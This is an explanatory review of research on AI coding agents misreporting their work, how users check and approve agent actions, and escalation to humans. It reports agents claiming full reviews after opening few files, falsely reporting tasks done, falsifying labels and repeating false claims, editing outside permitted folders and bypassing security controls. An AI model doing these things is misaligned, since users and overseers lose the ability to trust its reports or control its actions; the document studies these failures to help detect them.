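Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 but reported reading them all in full. Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so overlooking the last few files does not explain all the false claims.

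Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But an agent can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra had never opened 85 of the modules. By contrast, Opus 5 ended one proof review by saying how many proofs it had read line by line and calling 113 unread ones the main gap in its account.

The researchers had the judge assess every incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had made a false claim or only left out the gap, a distinction that doesn't affect the total judged misleading. Consistent verdicts could still be wrong, and a Claude model was judging other Claude models, but the count of unread files didn't depend on the judge because it came from the logs alone.

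The 67.9% applies to these scenarios, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made them demanding partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. But their standard for a complete review was very generous. In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent saw something from every file, it covered less than half of the lines.

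#### Missed defects

The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42%, and agents that had read from every file missed 32%.

Agents that admitted a gap did worst, missing 77% of the defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. This also means that the comparison between false claims and complete reviews mixes scenarios of different difficulty, so incomplete reading doesn't explain the whole gap between 58% and 32%. Reading still clearly mattered, since agents reported 83% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 2% when they had not.

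An honest report therefore doesn't indicate better work, but it lets the user see which files still need review. The only defect Opus 5 missed in its "not a sample" report was in one of the 46 files it hadn't opened, and the user had no reason to open that file.

Even a full reading doesn't guarantee an accurate report. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some of its reports it restated the faulty step in corrected form and approved it. In those reports it also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recalled the familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

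### False claims in everyday programming

To study real work, Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents in public software projects. They first looked for claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and they classified 339 of these by type. Some claims fitted more than one type, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

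| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said it should start normally. It hung. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent said a program never printed its closing message in trial mode. The user produced a trial run that contained it. |
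| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version. |

In most of these examples the agent had done real work. The plugin test had passed, the four items existed and the service was healthy. The agent then went from that result to a broader claim that was false.

We can't tell from these cases how common false claims are, because each case required a user to notice the false claim and the agent to concede it. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate sample of 435 reports and checked them against the logs, whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those had two or more. Their published figures imply that about one in five of the individual claims they could confirm or refute was unfaithful.

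Smyth and colleagues' agents gave misleading reports in 55% of all runs, but that figure and the one from the programming sample measure different things. In the programming sample, a report counts if even one number is wrong, while the file reviews tested only whether agents were honest about which files they had read. The programming sample also comes from people who chose to record their sessions, and it leaves out companies' private code.

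#### How users found out, and what followed

In Yang and colleagues' cases, users mostly found the problem by using the result or by noticing something that didn't fit. One asked how the list had jumped from 6 to 14. Others rebuilt the program and saw it fail again. A false claim with no visible consequence would be less likely to enter the collection.

Dealing with a disputed claim took users a median of three further messages and agents a median of 19 further actions. The agents' recorded working time had a median of 5.6 minutes and a mean of 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. These times exclude the gaps before each user message, so they leave out most of the time users spent reading, testing and working out what had gone wrong.

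Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The figure was still 31% without the messages that first raised the problem. But the comparison sessions weren't matched for how well the work was going, and people whose software doesn't work are likely to be annoyed even if the agent has accurately reported that it doesn't work.

### The code that went to the wrong branch

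One case shows how a report can be false even when every check behind it is real. A user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a shared program. A pull request follows one branch, or line of work, in one copy of the code. This one followed a branch in the contributor's own copy, known as a fork.

The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, and uploaded the result. It then reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to a new branch in the project's main copy, so the pull request had not changed. In Xu and colleagues' terms, E was 0 and R was 1.

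More tests would not have revealed this, because the tests checked the code, not where it had been uploaded. The upload had succeeded, so there was no error message. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts with the main program.

When the user questioned the report, the agent looked up which branch the pull request followed and uploaded the work again under that branch's name. The pull request still did not change. The agent eventually realised it was using the main copy instead of the fork, so it connected to the fork and uploaded the merged code there. This time it confirmed that the pull request contained the new code and had no conflicts.

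The agent could have made that last check, the one that mattered, before its first report. Even without it, the agent could have reported accurately by naming the branch and the copy it had used and saying that it had not yet looked at the pull request. The user would then have known where to look.

### What a report without a warning is worth

A warning about a gap helps the user only if the agent gives it when the work is incomplete. Unless agents reliably disclose gaps, users can't safely take the absence of a warning to mean that the work is complete.

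Smyth and colleagues' counts make it possible to estimate how reassuring that absence is. Agents admitted a gap in 152 of the 1,140 runs. In the other 988, the agent had read from every file 366 times, or 37%. Without looking at the report at all, a user could have put the chance of a complete review at 32%, so the lack of an admission told them very little. (The estimate assumes that no agent admitted a gap after reading from every file. If some did, the true figure is below 37%.)

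Better disclosure alone would have made the reports far more useful. If the agents had done the same work but disclosed nine in ten of their gaps, only about 77 incomplete reviews would have lacked an admission, and 83% of the reports without an admission would have described complete reviews.

A report with no warning is also more reliable when agents complete more of the work. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents or forbade it. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 in 600 runs to 195 in 600. By the same calculation, the chance that a report without an admission described a complete review rose from 48% to 69%. However, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, so users were less likely to get a warning when they needed one.

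It is safer to check the claim that the next decision depends on than only to ask the agent what it covered, which the prompts in the main study already did. Yang and colleagues recommend asking which version a result applies to, under what conditions the agent tested it and what remains unverified. Someone about to release software should confirm that the health check tested the new version, but may not need to recount the items on a to-do list.

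Software can do part of this checking. A program that counts opened files could print "175 of 221" beside an agent's claim to have read them all. For claims that are harder to check by counting, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Claims it did not flag were 97% likely to be faithful, compared with about 80% for claims in general. The same model caught only 60% of unfaithful claims when the researchers asked it directly to find them. FaithDetector's figures may be somewhat too high, because the detector and the human labels used to score it may share some errors.

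Xu and colleagues try to prevent false reports before they reach the user. While the agent works, their system uses the model's internal activity to estimate the risk of a false report. When the risk is high, the system prompts the agent to review its evidence and disclose anything it could not do. This cut false completion reports by an average of 41% in the small models they tested.

### What laboratories report about their own models

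AI companies now measure their models' false reports themselves and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, shows that the model's final report contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of training episodes, compared with 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 on the same set of training tasks.

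These rates are much lower than those Smyth and colleagues found. Anthropic's rate for Fable 5 is about 0.20% across all its training tasks, while in the file reviews the same model falsely claimed a full review in 39% of runs. The figures are compatible because Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, so its rate is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all misleading reports. The rate also covers every training episode, including those in which the model finished the task and left no unfinished work to misreport, whereas the file reviews were long enough that the models often didn't finish them. The training figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users will get a false report.

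Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which other Claude models tested the new model and scored its behaviour. The new model falsely claimed completion less often than earlier models, but its scores for failing to disclose its own bad or lazy behaviour were broadly similar to those of recent models. Anthropic acknowledges limited coverage of very long tasks, work shared among several agents and impossible tasks. These gaps matter here, given what the file reviews showed about long and delegated work.

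OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as Astra. When neither model had a working search tool, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. The rates don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behavior. The improvement is still encouraging because Sol had one of the worst records in the file reviews, giving misleading reports in 95% of its incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues did not test Astra.

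In a more realistic test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and had a monitor rate any misconduct from 0 to 4. The monitor gave Astra a 1 or 2 on 13.6% of tasks and Sol on 19.5%. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity misconduct, but these ratings cover other behaviour too, so neither figure is a rate of false reports. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. This suspicion may have improved Astra's behaviour. The difference in serious misconduct remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks, but OpenAI did not report whether the same was true of low-severity misconduct.

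Whether an overclaim is minor also depends on what the user does next. A false "all clean" does little harm if the user runs the check again, but a false report that a security fix is live could leave a service exposed for weeks.

Users also can't count on an agent to correct itself when they ask. The agents in Yang and colleagues' disputed cases all admitted the problem, but only because the researchers had selected cases with an admission. OpenAI's card also describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In some of the follow-up conversations, it repeated the false claims to a person or withheld the correction.

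## What users say about agents that failed them

Researchers can tell from logs that an agent's report was false, but not how much the user minded or what they did about it. Mittal and colleagues studied both by analysing complaints on Reddit and then surveying experienced users. Respondents considered obvious shortfalls, such as an unnecessary question, much less serious than failures they might not notice.

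### What people complain about

The Reddit posts date from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers used a language model to find cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories the researchers had drawn up.

The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. Agents stopped early in 4.5%, took consequential steps without asking in 4.2% and asked needlessly in 1.2%. Users complained about agents acting without asking more than three times as often as they complained about needless questions. That doesn't show that agents should ask more, because a user who lost files to an agent has more reason to post than one who had to click "continue".

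The collection contains almost no honest refusals because the researchers left out cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task. An agent that truthfully said it couldn't fix a bug would not usually count as a failure. The collection does include false claims of inability, such as an agent that told its user it could not email anyone although it had a connection to Gmail. The researchers classified this as an agent misstating which tools it has, a category that made up 3.1% of the failures.

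### Visible and hidden failures

In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users each read descriptions and short scenarios for five of the 23 categories. For each category, they reported whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Each category had 14 to 17 raters. The table gives the estimated severity of the five categories that differed significantly from the rest.

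| Failure | Share of Reddit failures | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 4.24 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 4.14 |
| Stopping early | 4.5% | 2.35 |
| Asking needlessly | 1.2% | 1.93 |
| Misstating which tools it has | 3.1% | 1.83 |

Across all 23 categories, the failures that users considered most serious were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice (severity and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61). These included false claims about completed actions and consequential steps taken without asking. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 classification of agent failures, suggests that this is concerning partly because an agent that works independently may return control only after it has acted, when the user has little or no chance to intervene.

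In these ratings, the three mildest categories of failure all resemble refusal in some way. An agent that wrongly says it can't send an invitation is in effect refusing needlessly, but users rated this kind of failure the least serious. They can see at once that the invitation hasn't gone out, and can send it themselves. If an agent falsely says it sent the invitation, they may find out only when nobody comes to the meeting.

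This is compatible with the experiments in which people were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. Those experiments measured satisfaction, not seriousness, and someone can find a refusal very annoying without thinking it serious. Participants may also have believed the false answers they rated, whereas the scenarios told people what had gone wrong.

The correlation doesn't prove that hiding a failure makes it more serious. Bypassing a security control can do great harm even if the user watches it happen, and a needless question would be a small problem even if nobody saw it. The category for stopping early also includes results that aren't openly partial. In one scenario, an agent announces that it has finished moving a website to a mobile app, but the user finds that several main features are missing. A better test would describe the same missing feature to everyone and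 vary only whether the agent had disclosed it.

### How people recover

Participants also described what they did, or would do, after each failure. Mittal and colleagues sorted the longer-term changes into new instructions, tighter permissions, more checking and less common measures. Among people who had experienced the failure, new instructions were the most common change, at 36%.

When an agent had exceeded its authority, users tended to restrict what it could do without asking. They checked the work themselves if the agent had made false reports or used tricks such as passing a test without solving the problem. This makes sense, because restricting an agent's permissions can stop it from deleting a database but can't make its reports true.

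Giving an agent new instructions is the easiest remedy, but it isn't reliable. In 13.0% of the Reddit failures, the second-largest category, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In a scenario the researchers based on real posts, a user tells an agent to work only in the folder for a payments service. The agent edits a file elsewhere, the user repeats the instruction, and a few minutes later the agent edits outside the folder again. Giving the agent access only to that folder would have been safer than repeating the instruction a third time.

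A single mistake can lead users to check much more than the work that failed. In another scenario, an agent reports that it has created one file and updated three others, but the new file is empty and the other three are unchanged. The user redoes the work by hand, then rechecks every other success the agent reported in that session, so even the accurate reports become less useful.

Severity ratings can understate the work an agent's failure creates for users. One participant discarded everything an agent had changed, redid the repair, and now reads the changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary. They rated the failure only "slightly serious" and were still somewhat likely to delegate similar tasks.

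People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while people who had experienced one more often changed their instructions or checked the work. Mittal and colleagues see this as a sign that experience makes people more pragmatic. But people who already restrict permissions may be less likely to experience some of these failures, which would produce the same pattern.

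### Does experience make people more tolerant?

Participants who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than participants who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. Mittal and colleagues compare this with research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to risks described to them than to risks they know from experience.

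Another explanation is that the people most upset by failures were not in the survey. The researchers wanted experienced users, and participants averaged 4.73 on a five-point scale of how often they used agents. Anyone who had given up on agents after a serious failure would probably not have qualified.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people experience a failure. Seventy find it a nuisance and rate its severity 2.5, while the other 30 find it a disaster and rate it 4.5. If those 30 stop using agents, a survey of current users will give an average of 2.5, although the average for all 100 was 3.1. People who had never experienced the failure but correctly guessed 3.1 would seem to exaggerate its severity by 0.6 points, the same gap as in the real survey.

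Nobody knows how many people have tried agents and stopped using them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 41% of whom did not use agents at work. The share who used no AI tools at all was 21%, up from 14% in the company's much larger 2025 survey. Some of the people not using agents may have tried them and stopped, but others may never have wanted one or may work for employers that forbid them.

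The two groups in Mittal and colleagues' survey also answered different questions. Those with experience of a failure rated their most recent incident, while the others read a scenario and imagined it happening to them. Some scenarios were alarming, such as one in which an agent departs from an agreed plan and wipes a company's entire live database. The most recent real incident of this kind was probably much less dramatic, and the people who experienced it knew how it had ended. Their lower ratings may therefore reflect milder incidents rather than greater tolerance.

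The same problem affects the finding that people with experience considered failures easier to notice, because they could rate only the failures they had noticed. Someone whose agent bypassed a security control without their knowledge would have reported no experience of it.

### Why complaints and memories don't measure frequency

A failure's share of complaints may not reflect how common it is. Mittal and colleagues tested this by comparing each failure's share of Reddit complaints with how many survey respondents had experienced it.

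| Failure | Share of Reddit failures | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounding too certain | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Across all the categories, the correlation between the two was 0.03, or practically zero. The researchers also asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any examples. Their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories, and how often they mentioned a category was also nearly uncorrelated (−0.06) with how many people had experienced it.

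The survey's figures are rough, which would weaken any correlation. A result of 11 out of 17 raters is compatible with a true share of about 40% to 80%. The figures also count people who have experienced a failure at least once, so an agent that flatters its user every day counts the same as one that did so once last year.

Complaint shares are also a poor guide to change over time, because they must add up to 100%. Complaints about agents ignoring instructions or departing from plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have got better at following instructions. But the share would also fall if those complaints stayed level while others increased, as complaints about wasted time and money did.

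All these methods miss failures that nobody notices. In the survey, failures that were easier to notice tended to be ones that more people had experienced (a correlation of 0.46), as one would expect if some hidden failures went uncounted. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine people who used AI chatbots daily to look up facts claimed never to have encountered a hallucination. Some may have been lucky, but others probably believed a false answer. To find out how often agents misreport their work, researchers need logs like those used in the audits, which found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of everyday programming reports.

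### How many people say they check

If hidden failures are the most serious, it matters how often people look for them. Several large surveys have measured this, but most concern chatbot or search answers, which are easier to check than an agent's work. *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026) comes from F-Secure, which sells security software, and *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) is a press release from Clear Spark Digital, a marketing firm. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries, and the Social Science Research Council has published a summary of the report's figures.

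| Survey | Respondents | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 1,500 AI users in the US and UK | 30% check answers regularly, 35% only sometimes, 36% rarely or never |
| Clear Spark Digital | 2,127 US adults | 17% check consistently |
| Reuters Institute | People who had seen AI answers in search results | 33% click the links always or often, 37% sometimes, 28% rarely or never |

These surveys disagree less than their headlines make it seem. Roughly two-thirds of people say they check AI answers at least sometimes, close to the three-quarters in the US survey by Kelley and colleagues. Between a sixth and a third say they do it habitually. A company could report either the "at least sometimes" figure or the "habitually" figure as the share of people who check AI answers.

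The choice of denominator can matter even more. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that 42% of people who used chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey said they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives the figure as 4% of everyone surveyed, including the large majority who don't get news from chatbots.

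In F-Secure's survey, 89.5% of respondents considered checking answers to be fully or mostly their own responsibility, three times the share who did it regularly. Neely (2026) notes in *Fluency should raise the standard of proof* that the most common reason for not checking, given by 47.3%, was that the answer "sounded right".

Even these modest claims may be too high. In the experiment on medical questions, participants said they had relied on the linked sources about twice as often as they opened one. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* reports Pew Research Center research using records of real searches, in which people clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% when it did not. Some of these people may have needed no further information, and the figures don't cover links inside the summary.

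#### Relying on AI without trusting it

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Yet KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 66% had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% could include people who skipped a check once on something trivial, so it doesn't measure how much work goes unchecked.

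People who don't check an AI's advice don't always follow it. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 cross-checked the information and 30 followed it, both lower rates than for search engines and health websites. Some people seem to have ignored doubtful advice, which takes less effort than checking it. Still, at least 18 must have followed the advice without cross-checking it.

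Developers report closer supervision. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% prevent them from making system changes without approval. But approving a change doesn't mean checking it well. In the experiment with planted faults, programmers did extra checks in nearly every task and still missed most of the silent faults.

### Do people want to hear "I don't know"?

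No large survey seems to have asked people directly whether they would prefer an AI system to admit ignorance or guess. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) comes close by asking 1,082 US adults what AI tools should be allowed to do, but that concerns refusals based on policy rather than ignorance. The best evidence on stated preferences is still the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, whose participants approved of refusals in principle but were least satisfied when they received them.

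Users' own accounts are just as mixed. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection had an agent that kept giving confident wrong answers, which the user considered worse than no answer. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes interviews with users of AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research that sometimes replies "I don't know". One user found that reply very useful, and others took it as a cue to rephrase their question. Two saw it as a limitation of the system rather than a sign of care. Another thought a good assistant should admit ignorance and suggest where else to look, as an honest person would.

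*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In one experiment, 310 people in the United States answered six questions and could decline any of them. One group could also consult answers that a language model had written earlier. A wrong answer from an AI system can therefore give an opinion to someone who would otherwise have admitted to having none, as well as mislead someone who already had one.

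An abstention avoids this only if the user doesn't get the same wrong answer somewhere else. One user warned that if AVA kept saying "I don't know", "I'm just going to go and use Google". That may work out well if the search leads to a reliable source, but the first thing they see may be another AI-generated answer.

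## Asking permission and handing over to a person: field studies and reported cases

An agent that can't safely continue can escalate to a person instead of refusing or guessing. It might ask its user for permission to delete a folder. The user knows the project and can answer in seconds, but may stop reading such questions after a hundred of them. A company's chatbot might instead transfer a customer to an employee, who will probably read the question but may not be free for twenty minutes and knows nothing about the conversation.

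### How often users approve, decline and interrupt

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

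A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests. Most commands are harmless, so someone who examined every request carefully might still approve nearly all of them. Plans aren't a fair comparison, because a user can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, while few people would prefer an alternative to a command that lists the files in a folder.

Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, where a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step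 in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by reason, the most common (32%) was that the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The comparison also leaves out people who gave up on the product before reaching 750 sessions, perhaps because letting the agent run had gone badly.

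Claude Code also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

Developers seem to want agents to ask about the direction of the work. The survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers step in mainly when an agent departs from the purpose or scope of the task. Of those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to check with them when instructions were ambiguous. *SWE-chat* (2026), which describes the coding sessions used in the audit of programming reports, includes a case where a user asked an agent to update a project's README file and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request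 word for word. Asking permission for each command would not have helped much, because the user had never wanted an installation.

### How approval becomes routine

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read and approved each request by hand called it "exhausting".

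This resembles habituation to browser warnings, but permission requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request didn't tell the user what they needed to know. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, so reading the request carefully hardly helps.

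Many people turn off permission requests. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

OpenAI saw the same habits with its agent Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the burden in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have needed a user's approval. At five seconds each, those approvals would take an hour. When a second AI agent reviewed the 720 instead, it approved 713 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the blocks, so the user had to answer only three questions.

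#### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test how well people catch a dangerous request among ordinary ones. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

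The company published these figures to explain why it was making that check the default. The conditions were also unfavourable to people, because the testers were working in a test environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had seen few requests, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures.

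The automatic check may also do less well on real cases, where the danger often depends on what the user meant. In an earlier test on 52 unauthorised actions from real sessions, Anthropic's check missed 17%. When it missed one, it had usually identified the action as risky but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't clearly agreed to overwriting the change's history.

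#### Growing trust or fading attention?

In ordinary work, it is hard to tell whether people approve more because they check less. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents for public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of those reviews. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

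Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers who find fewer faults will also comment less and approve more often. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure the code's quality, so reviewers may have been responding sensibly to better code. Planting faults in some of the later code would help distinguish these explanations.

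#### Asking less often does not guarantee more care

If the only problem were that agents ask permission too often, people should make better decisions when asked less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something close to this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

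One group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant to decide, including all seven that went too far. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
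|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| AI model checked first | 10.0 | 46% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 60% |

People who wrote rules saw fewer requests but let through more of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling firmly in control.

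Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate for unrequested actions from 40% to 32%. The gap between groups is also slightly uncertain because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules. More generally, a permission request prompts people to consider whether an action seems useful, and they can easily forget to consider whether they had asked for it.

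### Acting without consent and holding back after it

Asking fewer questions also risks removing the ones that matter. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) describe two opposite errors, acting without the user's consent and holding back after the user has clearly given it. In one kind of test, the user asks the agent to "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user hasn't approved, and the agent should ask before sending it. In a matched version, the user says yes and the agent must then send it, so an agent can't do well by never sending anything.

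A safeguard against actions the user has not agreed to can also make an assistant take the right action less often. When the researchers added checks to their own assistant, Fo, it did something the user had not agreed to in 10 of 172 test runs, compared with 20 of 173 without the checks. But in the matched versions, it took the right action in 91% of runs with the checks and 93% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

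The authors work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, so they had a commercial interest in the result. Their "trust" score is the share of test runs in which the agent took no action without the user's agreement. The user was another AI model, and the score does not measure trust as users experience it. Separating the two errors is still useful, particularly because experienced users consider needless questions one of the mildest failures and unapproved consequential actions much more serious.

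### From a chatbot to a member of staff

A customer service chatbot usually can't settle a difficult case by asking the customer for permission, because the customer doesn't know the company's rules either. Handing the case to an employee is more useful. How much this inconveniences the customer depends on when the handover happens, how long the customer waits and whether they have to start again.

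Suppose that reaching an employee takes 10 minutes and solving the problem takes another 5, so going straight to a person takes 15 minutes. A chatbot takes 3 minutes and solves a share p of problems. The other customers then wait for an employee and spend 2 extra minutes repeating what they told the chatbot. The average time is

3 + (1 − p) × 17 minutes,

which is less than 15 minutes if the chatbot solves more than about 29% of problems. If the chatbot passed on its notes and nobody had to repeat anything, 20% would be enough. If it kept each customer for 10 minutes before giving up, it would have to solve about 71%. Handing over early is therefore most valuable when the chatbot is unlikely to succeed, and a chatbot that recognises those cases at once can save even more time.

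People are warier of chatbots than this calculation suggests they should be. In paid online experiments, the operations researchers Evgeny Kagan, Brett Hathaway and Maqbool Dada found that people chose a chatbot less often than they would if they were only trying to save time. A major reason was reluctance to start with a service that might fail and transfer them, which the researchers call "gatekeeper aversion". Telling people the average wait and what the chatbot could and couldn't do made them more willing to use it. These were choices in an experiment, so they can't show whether customers with a real complaint would come back.

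An older survey, described by Matthew Dixon, Karen Freeman and Nicholas Toman in a 2010 *Harvard Business Review* article, connects repetition and effort with customers' intention to return. It covered more than 75,000 people who had used customer service by phone or through channels such as web chat. More than half had to explain their problem again, and a similar share were transferred. Among customers who said that getting help took little effort, 94% intended to buy from the company again. However, the survey measured intentions rather than purchases, and customers with simple problems would report less effort however good the service was.

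In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64% preferred companies not to use AI in customer service, and their most common concern was that it would become harder to reach a person. Even a well-explained handover reassures a customer only if a person then answers. None of these studies randomly varied when a chatbot handed real customers over, which is the evidence a company would most need.

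### Three reported cases

Two of the best-known public failures of AI systems began when a customer service system answered questions it should have handed over to a person. A third began when an agent took an action without asking permission, which it should have done first.

#### Air Canada's bereavement fares

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not reduce a fare after the journey.

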